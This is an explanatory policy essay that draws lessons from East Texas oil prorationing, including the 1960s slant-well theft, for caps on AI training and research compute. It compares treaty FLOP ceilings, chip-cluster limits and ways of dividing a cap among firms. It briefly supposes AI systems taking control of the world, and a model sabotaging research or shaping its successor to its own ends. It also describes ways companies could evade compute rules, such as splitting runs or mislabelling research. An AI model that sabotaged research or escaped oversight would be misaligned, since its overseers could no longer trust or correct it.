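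Opinion among East Texas operators shifted before enforcement changed. In June 1932, 90% of them signed a request to bring prorationing back. In November the legislature let the commission limit output to market demand, and compliance improved. But state inspectors still had to find excess production at individual wells, and the state had no power over oil once it left Texas.

### Moving the control to the carriers

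The federal government had power over trade between states, and in 1933 the National Industrial Recovery Act allowed the president to ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state limits. Roosevelt imposed the ban that July. The Panama Refining Company, which owned a refinery in the East Texas town of Kilgore but no wells, sued to stop officials from enforcing the rules. In January 1935 the Supreme Court ruled for the company and struck down the oil provision because Congress had not stated when the president should use this power.

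Congress replaced the provision within weeks. The Connally Hot Oil Act, which became law on February 22, 1935, banned the shipments directly instead of leaving the decision to the president. According to Jasinski's *Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935* (2010), the maximum penalties were a $2,000 fine and six months in prison. The government could also seize the oil.

The act set no federal quota. It defined "contraband oil" as oil produced, moved or taken out of storage in excess of what state law allowed (U.S. Code, 2006). The definition generally also covered products made from the oil, so a refinery could not make contraband oil legal by turning it into gasoline.

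Where the president found it necessary, oil needed a certificate of clearance before it could leave the state. Under the U.S. Code, a federal board had to issue the certificate if it determined that the oil was not contraband, and could refuse only after giving the applicant a chance to be heard. The first board opened in Kilgore under an order of March 1, 1935. It handled shipping requests, known as tenders, and worked with the Railroad Commission to inspect wells and identify violators, according to the National Archives at Fort Worth's *Records of the United States Geologic Survey*.

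The certificate required a shipper to show that his oil was lawful before a pipeline or railway moved it, whereas at the well an inspector had to show that the operator had produced too much. Under 15 U.S.C. § 715g, a carrier that refused oil for lack of a certificate owed the shipper no damages. A carrier that accepted oil with a certificate that looked valid faced no penalty, even if the oil later turned out to be contraband. Carriers therefore had little reason to accept oil without a certificate. The commission still had thousands of wells to watch, but much less hot oil could reach distant buyers unless a carrier broke the law too.

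*The Oil Wars* and the National Archives describe the enforcement but don't estimate illegal volumes before or after 1935, so the amount of hot oil the certificates stopped is uncertain. Their effect is also hard to isolate because Texas had strengthened its law and the Supreme Court had upheld Oklahoma's prorationing. But Congress saw a need for the ban in 1933 and again in 1935, after the new Texas law was in force, which suggests that the state could not stop the trade alone. The government kept the system for decades. In 1941 it extended the Kilgore board's work beyond East Texas, and the board eventually concentrated on nine states. Its successor, set up in 1963, still had its headquarters in Kilgore.

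### The slant-well scandal

In the early 1960s investigators found that some East Texas operators had been stealing their neighbours' oil through slanted wells, which started on one lease and ended under another. These wells had allowables and produced within them. Slant drilling had legitimate uses, such as reaching oil under a riverbed or the sea, but the edges of the East Texas field had gone dry, and an owner there could get oil only from under someone else's lease.

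From 1948, the commission required anyone who wanted to drill a slanted well to get permission in advance. An independent survey company then had to measure the finished well and send the result straight to the commission. The *Official report to the House of Representatives of the 58th Legislature* (Texas House General Investigating Committee, 1963) describes a 1950 well that was slanted although all its papers showed it ending where it should.

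The thieves also used the exemption for marginal wells. In East Texas, a well that could produce more than 20 barrels a day could run on only eight days a month, while a marginal well could run every day. The Texas Observer (1974), reprinting a report from the time, describes how operators evaded the limit. A typical lease might have five wellheads but only one working well, a slanted one. Hidden pipes carried some of its oil to the four "dummy" wells, and the operator reported five marginal wells. If the slanted well produced 100 barrels a day, he could sell 3,000 barrels in a 30-day month. If he had reported it honestly, he could have sold at most 800, and only if the field's rules let the well run at full rate on all eight days.

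A careful gauger would have found nothing wrong at the lease tank, since the volume on the run ticket could be correct. The producer's report, the pipeline's receipt and the refinery's records could all agree, because all of them relied on the operator's statement that the oil came from his own five wells.

Accounts differ on how the fraud came to light. According to the Observer, a Shell foreman found drilling mud surging out of a company well one April morning. Another operator, drilling from a lease more than 3,000 feet away, had slanted his well into Shell's pipe. The commission's chairman, William Murray, credited his staff, who had listed marginal leases whose production had risen substantially for no apparent reason. The foreman's discovery may have started the investigation, and the staff's list may have guided it.

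When the commission asked to survey suspect wells, the first 31 operators refused. It then ordered their pipelines closed, and they gave in because they had no market for their oil. Of the first eight wells the commission tried to survey, seven ended under someone else's lease, and the operators had jammed the eighth to block the survey, according to The Texas Observer. One company filled its wells with cement just before the investigators arrived. Thirty Texas Rangers guarded the state's men, according to Time.

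The state had no budget for the surveys, so companies with an interest in the outcome paid for nearly all of them. By July 19, 1962, they had given the attorney general, Will Wilson, $178,775, most of it from major oil companies with wells in the middle of the field. Wilson told The Texas Observer (1962) that the donors did not choose which wells to survey and that he saw nothing wrong with the arrangement. But the companies paying for the investigation were likely victims of the theft, and they had so far not been accused of anything.

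Murray told legislators that only a conspiracy among operators, survey companies and his own employees could have hidden the drilling. One of those employees, a district engineer responsible for reporting slanted wells, earned $9,000 a year, but according to testimony before the same panel, $31,000 in cheques went into his bank account. The commission dismissed him for refusing a lie-detector test. He and the survey companies were supposed to check the operators independently, and the conspiracy Murray described would have needed the help of both.

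Estimates of the theft varied. By late July 1962 surveys had confirmed 64 slanted wells. Wilson thought there were at least 100, with illegitimate allowables for 300 to 700 wells, counting the dummies. He had earlier considered 400 slanted wells possible and put the potential theft at $40 million. Cargill, a writer whose father drilled six of the wells, estimates nearly 400 wells and up to 20 million barrels from 1946 onwards. Twenty million barrels is less than 1% of the roughly three billion the field had produced by then. It is the best available estimate of illegal output in East Texas after 1935, though it covers only slanted wells. Some of the victims sued, and Judge Bell, of a federal appeals court, records a judgment against one lease owner for oil that slanted wells had taken from neighboring leases.

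### Lessons for a compute cap

Texas curbed evasion more successfully at the few places oil had to pass through than at the wells. A compute regulator also has such places, since a few companies make advanced chips and large cloud providers rent many of them out. It could require a certificate before a chip maker delivers chips or a cloud provider starts a large job, and protect suppliers that refuse customers without one. The control would be weaker for a company that already owns its chips, because it can train without going through a supplier.

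Comparing a developer's figures with a cloud provider's records would catch a company that under-reported its chip-hours, but not one that reported the right number and lied about their purpose. Recording research as work for customers, for example, would be the compute version of drilling a slanted well. Murray's staff were right to look for unexplained increases in output. An auditor could look for a company whose reported compute for customers doubles while its customer traffic stays flat. The public should pay for such audits, since a regulator that depends on money from a company's rivals will have trouble appearing impartial.

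Federal law also backed the oil states' limits. Texas set its own, and the federal Connally Act made it a crime to ship oil produced above a state's limit across state lines. A national cap on compute has no such backing, because no government has authority over all the countries to which a developer could move its work. A treaty could fill part of that gap if each member agreed to outlaw, in its own territory, compute used in violation of another member's cap.

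## Treaty drafts: ceilings on the size of a single training run

Several treaty drafts would outlaw any training run above a stated number of FLOP. The ceilings apply to single runs, not to research, and no government has adopted one. All are meant to keep AI systems from escaping human control, yet they range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The limits that Texas set for the East Texas field during 1931 ranged from 90,000 to 400,000 barrels a day, less than a fivefold difference. Texas could look at prices and unsold oil to see whether a limit was far off, but treaty writers have to guess how much compute makes a model dangerous.

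### What the drafts would ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the first drafts. Member states would prohibit companies and armies from developing, possessing or using AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security rules and outside audits. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, however little compute it takes. It would not cap the size of chip clusters, but states would have to report where their large concentrations of advanced chips are. *Taking control* (2023), a related policy paper, recommends the same starting cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

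Miotti's figure had risen a thousandfold within a year and a half. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and others published in April 2025, bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and requires a licence from 10²⁵, according to the comparison of draft thresholds in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The plan also bans computing speeds above 10¹⁹ operations a second (about 10,000 H100s) and requires a licence from 10¹⁷ (about 100).

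Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, current version 2025) uses the same two FLOP figures. Its example policy caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of running a finished model at 10²⁰ operations a second. The US government would begin by asking companies that are based or do business in the country, or that use American-made chips, to stop any run that might pass the training cap. Within about a year, companies would have to enter every run above 10²⁵ FLOP in a federal database, and chip makers would have to meet the essay's requirements for hardware in fast clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten class the rule at 10²⁵ as licensing, although the example starts with registration.

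*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that could stop training runs above whatever limit governments chose. It mentions 10²⁵ FLOP, along with a cluster speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, only as examples of thresholds in other proposals that trigger closer scrutiny. A later paper, which Koopmanschap also helped write, nonetheless lists 10²⁵ FLOP as the earlier paper's ceiling.

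*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest and most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and aims to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at every cognitive task, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to the coalition's technical body and use only approved training methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, which in this draft includes any training of a model that predates the treaty.

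The draft is inconsistent about the middle band. Article IV lets either country's inspectors refuse a run, but the commentary on that article describes the band as requiring "reporting but not approval". The article presumably takes precedence. A variant on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a halt, is more lenient. It allows a run to go ahead if the agency does not answer within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline without limit.

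| Draft | Bans runs above | Supervises runs from | Limit on speed or cluster size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | No figure | 10²⁰ operations a second, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ operations a second; licence from 10¹⁷ |
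| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ operations a second; licence from 10¹⁸ |

The last column matters because a cluster's speed determines how long its owner would need to break the ceiling. A cluster at the limit in *A Narrow Path* would take 10²⁷ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10²⁰ operations a second, it would take 116 days. The two example figures in Al Ramiah and colleagues, 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ operations a second, are poorly matched, since a cluster that fast would pass the ceiling in about 28 hours, leaving inspectors almost no time to notice.

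### Why MIRI chose a number below the frontier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained its figures in a separate post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The institute would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can tell what that is until a developer has trained the model, and a dangerous model might then be impossible to contain. The agreement limits FLOP instead because a developer can estimate the count before a run starts and inspectors can check it from outside.

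The post admits that "nobody knows" how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous system. The usual forecasting tool is a scaling law, a formula fitted to small training runs that predicts how a much larger model's errors will shrink as compute grows. It is of little help here because the error it predicts is a statistical measure of how well the model guesses text, which researchers would still have to connect to abilities that matter in the world. The formula also assumes fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly.

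MIRI concludes that governments should be cautious, like a driver in fog who should brake because there is a cliff somewhere ahead. By its account, the frontier models of 2025 already seemed close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had said they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The treaty would also take a year or two to come into force, and algorithmic progress in that time would make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable.

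The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what developers had already used by 2025. MIRI gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, both close to the frontier at the time, and estimates that a run at the ceiling would cost about a million dollars. On the estimate MIRI uses, algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year, and MIRI suspects the recent rate is higher. After two years at that rate, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what used to take 9 × 10²⁴, which is more than either model used. A ceiling that took effect then could immediately allow better models than the ones it was meant to stay below.

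Scher and colleagues would also ban much AI research, because their ceiling on training runs depends on it. Without the ban, they argue, the compute needed for a dangerous model would keep falling until ordinary consumer computers were enough, and no tolerable system of inspection could last more than a few years. The research ban is the most intrusive part of their plan.

The draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for limits below the existing maximum. However, it would not require anyone to scrap existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download, so governments could not stop people from using them. The draft lets people keep using existing models and modify them within the post-training limit.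 Miotti's ban on possession and use has no such exception in its main articles, and governments could hardly enforce it against copies on private computers.

Texas made a similar allowance in 1965, when it applied a new schedule of maximums to newly discovered fields and left older fields on the old one. For AI models, the allowance would favour the companies that had trained the largest ones before the treaty, because they could keep selling them while no newcomer could lawfully train one as large.

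### The limit of 16 chips

To support their ceiling, Scher and colleagues would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility, open to inspection, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links carrying more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a job. Owners could not split up a cluster or rotate chips among sites to get under the threshold. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, under monitoring, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely.

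The number 16 comes from the time a group would need to break the ceiling with chips that nobody monitors. The H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second are for 16-bit numbers, and it performs about twice as many on the shorter 8-bit numbers that developers have begun to use in training. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and chips that run at half their top speed:

16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

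10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 63.1 million seconds, or about 730 days

A group with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore cross the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the ceiling. Sixteen chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues accept that clusters this small would be hard to find, and say the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

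One reader objected online that the limit of 16 H100 chips was too strict. The reader argued that the largest training runs of the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had caused no catastrophe, and that 16 H100s running at half speed on 16-bit numbers would need 1,981 years to match one. The reader thought 50 years would be enough protection and, allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, calculated a limit of about 64 chips. A member of the drafting team replied that most of the disagreement came from the target, since the treaty aims to stop runs of 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 5 × 10²⁶, and that the chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Someone else pointed out that algorithms had improved far more than tenfold over the previous 50 years.

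The drafters calculate that 64 chips would take about 183 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so anyone who accepts that ceiling has a good reason to reject 64 chips. The reader's complaint is better aimed at the ceiling itself, where it has some force because MIRI agrees that the much larger models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerned it. The dispute is over how much safety margin a treaty should include when the danger level is unknown, which calculations about chips can't settle.

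### What a run ceiling leaves free

A ceiling on the size of a training run is like a production limit on each oil well with no limit on the field's total output. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s that together perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, it could complete a run of the maximum size in under three hours and more than 3,000 of them in a year. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, it could complete three in a year. Under either ceiling, it could keep every chip running all year.

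Under a per-run ceiling, the regulator doesn't have to divide a total among companies, because the limit is the same for everyone and one company's run doesn't reduce what another may use. Dividing up oil production kept the Railroad Commission in court for decades.

Much research happens in small runs, which is a problem for a ceiling on run size. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) used a catalogue of past improvements in AI methods to estimate how many would have fallen under a given limit on operations or hardware. It concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If compute use keeps growing, however, the median improvement in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding those that need almost none, and about 1,000 H100s. A ceiling at MIRI's level might then hinder roughly half of these improvements, while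 one of 10²⁷ would hinder very few. These estimates rely on past improvements, though, and researchers under a cap would presumably look for ways to test the same ideas with less compute.

Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer could also split one large run into pieces that each stay under the limit on a chip or cluster, and that inspectors would catch this only if they could link the pieces. *Keep the Future Human* addresses a related workaround, training a small model on the output of a large one, by counting the compute of both. But it doesn't count trial models that researchers discard on their own judgment, so a company could still use unlimited compute on experiments.

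A few provisions in the drafts are closer to an oil allowable. *Keep the Future Human* describes a metered licence, under which a chip's user may do a set amount of training or running and then needs new permission. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose the same for individual chips, with a FLOP budget that a regulator can renew or refuse to renew. A budget renewed monthly would limit the rate of work, as the Texas orders did. Scher and colleagues come closest to capping the field's total compute, since their coalition could limit the number of AI chips the world produces each year. That limit is meant to stop countries from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty, but if it held, it would also restrict how much training and research everyone could do.

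### Who could change the number

Every draft that spells out revision rules treats its initial ceiling as provisional. Miotti's treaty calls its thresholds "imperfect proxies" and has member states review the ban every year in Geneva. A new international agency would then take over adjusting the thresholds. Miotti expects them to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. In *Taking control*, an international body called MAGIC would adjust the thresholds.

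Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts meet regularly and that regulators be able to act quickly on its advice, as the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to do with its FLOP thresholds. They suggest that the panel lower the threshold each time a model uses less compute to match an earlier model's score on a broad set of tests. They don't trust such tests to detect danger, since a test can miss a risk nobody has thought of, but they think tests can show how much more a developer gets from each FLOP. They leave open which tests to use, and they would add a large safety margin.

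In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body proposes changes, and either the United States or China can veto them. The body's director may change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. Any lasting change, whether it tightens or loosens the rule, therefore needs both governments' agreement. This is a weakness because, if algorithms keep improving while the two countries are deadlocked, the ceiling stays at 10²⁴ FLOP and the models trained under it become more capable.

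In Texas, two of the three commissioners could change a limit, and they could soon tell from buyers' requests, stocks and prices whether the last order had been wrong. A ceiling on training runs gives much less feedback. No one can count the useful models that go untrained because the ceiling is too low, and the first clear sign that it is too high might be the disaster it was meant to prevent. More frequent review would not fix this unless the reviewers had new evidence, which is the best argument for the regular tests that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

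### When a ceiling would end

Texas's cuts in oil production ended on their own once demand rose to match what the wells could produce, as it did in 1972. A ceiling on training runs that rests on a judgment of risk has no such automatic end, so it needs a rule for when to raise or remove it.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions but leave the details open: a field of safety research with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Governments might add conditions about problems such as unemployment. Miotti's agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build and release such systems safely.

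Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a treaty limiting training compute might end, assuming China and the NATO countries have signed it. None of the earlier treaties he reviewed, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, includes a condition for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave.

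He then graded seven ways to end or relax a ceiling. He gives the most weight to accuracy, meaning that the condition for easing the ceiling tracks whether the risk has fallen, even when companies try to game it. Next comes sovereignty, or how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can see that the condition has been met, and precedent is how well similar rules have worked before.

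| Way to end or relax the ceiling | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents for a period | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
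| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later body writes the condition | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgment, but the pattern is plausible. An end date is easy to check but doesn't measure danger, and companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend the last years preparing for a rush of larger training runs. If the limit ends after a period without incidents, anyone who wants it to stay can cause one, and such a period shows only that the permitted models were safe. Progress in safety is the right thing to measure, but experts disagree on how. Finke mentions tests in which paid attackers try to make a model produce harmful output, and research that tries to explain a model's output fully from its internal workings, but recommends neither as sufficient.

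Finke's own proposal would keep the ceiling in place for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. An extension needs agreement, so a deadlock would probably end the limit, which gives a state that wants to resume training a reason not to agree. Under the MIRI draft, a deadlock would leave the ceiling in place. A treaty writer has to decide which of these failures is worse, and Finke's choice suits governments that would not sign without a way out.

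Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the treaty buying enough chips to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data center so far is about four months, so the notice period would give members time to respond. Withdrawal clauses have caused trouble before. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause, and many states still don't accept North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke would omit the clause if every country able to develop frontier AI had signed.

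*Keep the Future Human* proposes that the United States pause first, with the option to lift the pause if other countries refuse to follow. Commissioner Sitton's 2020 draft order for Texas oil required no cut until other producers had removed 4 million barrels a day. That condition would have protected Texas from cutting alone, but the order never took effect. Aguirre's pause could begin without waiting for other countries, though American companies could lose ground while the government waited for their response.

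## Policy proposals of 2026: limiting a company's research compute and dividing the limit among firms

If a cap applies only to single training runs, a company can use its remaining chips for experiments, so several proposals of 2026 would limit all of a company's research compute. They followed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed in late July. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development is the use of AI systems to build better ones.

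The request was for tools rather than a particular limit. By November two researchers had proposed a limit of 15% of each company's compute. Under such a cap, the regulator must decide how much research each company may do.

### The options of August

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, responded to the letter within about a week. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out four options, which they called tentative. They thought the government would need almost no preparation to order companies to slow down. They favoured starting with American companies, partly because Chinese developers copy American models and methods and so would slow down too.

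The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Lifland and colleagues see a pause as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready. In June, felipecalerof had argued in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* against relying on a pause, because it does not gain the most time when capabilities are most dangerous. felipecalerof prefers layered limits on research compute and a tax on deploying very capable models.

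Another option would set minimum shares, requiring a company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research. The company would have to publish all the code and results from the safety research, with few exceptions. Auditors would not need to judge whether a project makes AI safer or merely more capable, because a company that hid capabilities work in its safety share would have to publish work its rivals could use. The government would raise or lower the minimums based on its measurements of how capable the models were becoming.

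Those example figures leave 5% for everything else, which is probably too little. In a sample breakdown that Dean and Larsen published in November, 7% of a company's compute is idle and 4% runs misuse monitors. That company could not meet the two minimums even if it stopped capabilities research, unless the regulator left idle chips out of the count.

Lifland and colleagues also suggest that a company be allowed to use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of the model's training. A model finished in January 2027 could not help build its successors until October. The delay would also postpone any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or shape the next model to its own ends. Every company would wait equally long, so the regulator would have no limit to divide among them. Lifland and colleagues would adopt either this delay or the minimum shares,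 but not both.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a shorter delay on November 30. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on later models, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, though smaller research runs continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's leaders replied within hours, proposing instead flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become.

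The last of the August options would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might require less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best rule if the government runs it well, because a company could move faster whenever it had good evidence of safety. They also consider it the easiest for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse, because risk estimates are subjective. The example limit is also not very strict, since a company that stayed just under 1% every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), and three such companies would together run a risk of about 30%.

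### The 15% cap

Dean and Larsen, who also worked on the August options, proposed in November that from January 2027 a company should use no more than 15% of its compute for capabilities research. A company that uses 66%, as in their example, would have to cut that share by more than three-quarters. The limit covers any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This keeps companies from using safety benefits to exempt research from the limit, but some useful safety work would have to share the 15% with model training.

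They estimate that the cap would cause a delay of roughly a year in the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems do most AI research. They think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking control, and would use the time to set up a more lasting regime, such as an international agreement. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and are "not very confident in any given detail".

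The estimate assumes a 15% limit starting in January 2027. The cap covers AI research agents as well as training runs, and the estimate depends on this. Any such estimate also needs assumptions about how much research slows when it gets fewer chips and how fast the stock of chips grows.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. In the model, the company's compute doubles every six months and the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so halving research compute reduces the pace to 71%. Under these assumptions, cutting research from 50% of the company's compute to 25% delays the arrival of the more capable AI by 4.1 months.

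The same formula gives a figure for the cut from 66% to 15%, if the company still needs 18 months at full speed:

relative pace of research = √(0.15 ÷ 0.66) = 0.477

delay = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ 0.477) − 18 ≈ 9 months

The 12 is the number of months in which research capacity doubles, and the 1.83 represents the research the company would have done in 18 months at full speed. If the stock of chips did not grow, the work would take 2.1 times as long and the delay would be almost 20 months. Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year is a reasonable guess because it lies between these results, but a different assumption about chip purchases could easily double the answer.

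A percentage cap also holds research compute below its original level only temporarily. The company in the example would be back to its original amount of research compute once its stock of chips had grown 4.4-fold, which takes about 13 months if the stock doubles every six. Gan took that rate from one company's recent spending and treats it as fast. The company would still be behind where it would have been without the cap. A regulator that wanted to hold research down for longer would have to lower the percentage regularly or set the cap as an amount of compute.

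These models may understate the delay. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a separate model of a tenfold cut, assumes that a company never has to start training from scratch. Some advances may require a new design and a new training run, which would take much longer with a tenth of the chips.

### A cap that waits for a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes a narrower proposal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move resources from only the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

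Fist and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure that automation would greatly speed up AI development or cause severe harm, and they do not know whether the benefits of slowing down would exceed the costs, especially if the government regulates badly. They still want the government to prepare, partly because they expect that a political backlash against AI would otherwise produce worse policies, such as broad bans on new data centers.

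They test any measure against five criteria. It should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and do little damage if the danger turns out to be small. It should not penalise the more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that is likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few firms. The 15% cap does well on the spread of existing AI because it moves chips to customers. It does badly on targeting because it restricts harmless capabilities research as much as dangerous research. Whether it would favour a few firms depends on how the regulator divides the cap among companies.

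A cap that starts only when companies pass a threshold has the same weakness as the Texas law. In 2020 the Railroad Commission avoided ordering a cut in oil production by making no finding on waste. A regulator that did not want to restrict AI companies could likewise decline to find that they had passed the threshold. A cap that starts on a fixed date avoids this problem but may start too early or too late.

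### Dividing a cap among three companies

Suppose three companies own 4 million, 2 million and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and each uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research before the cap. The regulator could apply the 15% limit to each company's own chips, allowing them 600,000, 300,000 and 75,000 for research. Or it could fix the total at their sum, 975,000, as Texas fixed a number of barrels, and then divide that total among the companies.

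The table gives each company's limit in thousands of H100-equivalents. An exempt company is assumed to keep using 66% of its chips for research.

| Rule | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% of each company's chips | 600 | 300 | 75 | 975 |
| Fixed total, equal shares | 325 | 325 | 325 | 975 |
| 15% of chips, smallest exempt | 600 | 300 | 330 | 1,230 |
| Fixed total shared by chips, smallest exempt | 430 | 215 | 330 | 975 |
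| 15% of chips, largest buys 1 million more | 750 | 300 | 75 | 1,125 |
| Fixed total shared by chips, largest buys 1 million more | 650 | 260 | 65 | 975 |

With equal shares, the smallest company could use 65% of its chips for research and the cap would barely affect it, while the largest could use only 8%. The largest company would then have a reason to split, much as an oil producer would have a reason to drill an extra well. If it put half its chips into a new company, four firms would share the total at 243,750 each, and its owners would control 487,500 instead of 325,000.

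Exempting the smallest company would more than quadruple its limit, from 75,000 to 330,000. If the other two companies kept their 15% limits, the industry's research compute would rise by 26%. If the total stayed fixed, their limits would fall to just under 11% of their chips. Exempting one small company has a modest effect, but twenty exempt companies might take most of a fixed total, as marginal wells did in East Texas.

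Under either version of a limit based on current stocks, a company can raise its research limit by buying chips. If the limit is 15% of its own chips, the largest company gains 150,000 for research by buying a million. It has to buy nearly seven chips to add one to its research, which is a strong deterrent unless customers can use the other six. If the total for all companies is fixed, it gains only 50,000, all taken from its competitors, whose limits fall from 15% to 13% of their chips although they have done nothing.

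A regulator could stop this by basing each company's share on its chip count on a past date, but it would then have to reserve part of the total for newcomers or let them buy a share from another company.

### Past use, auctions and trading

Pollution regulators have also had to divide a limit among companies. Many use cap-and-trade, in which companies receive permits (allowances) for a limited amount of pollution and may trade them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a version for AI that would ration the electricity companies use to run finished models for customers. It would not limit training or research.

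Bornstein and Bedi would ration the service to customers and leave research free, because they want to reduce energy use and help smaller companies, and they thought a cap on all computing would be "detrimental to state-of-the-art research". Their plan therefore works against a research cap like Dean and Larsen's, which would move chips from research to customers. A government that did both would leave companies with few lawful uses for their chips. Some of the methods Bornstein and Bedi describe for dividing a limit could still apply to research.

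The simplest, called grandfathering, gives each company a fixed fraction of what it used in the past. Suppose the largest of the three companies had been using 40% of its chips for research, the middle one 60% and the smallest 80%. That makes 1.6 million, 1.2 million and 400,000, or 3.2 million altogether. To get down to 975,000, each keeps about 30% of its past use:

| | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
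| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past research compute | 1,600,000 | 1,200,000 | 400,000 |
| New limit | 487,500 | 365,600 | 121,900 |
| Limit as a share of its chips | 12% | 18% | 24% |

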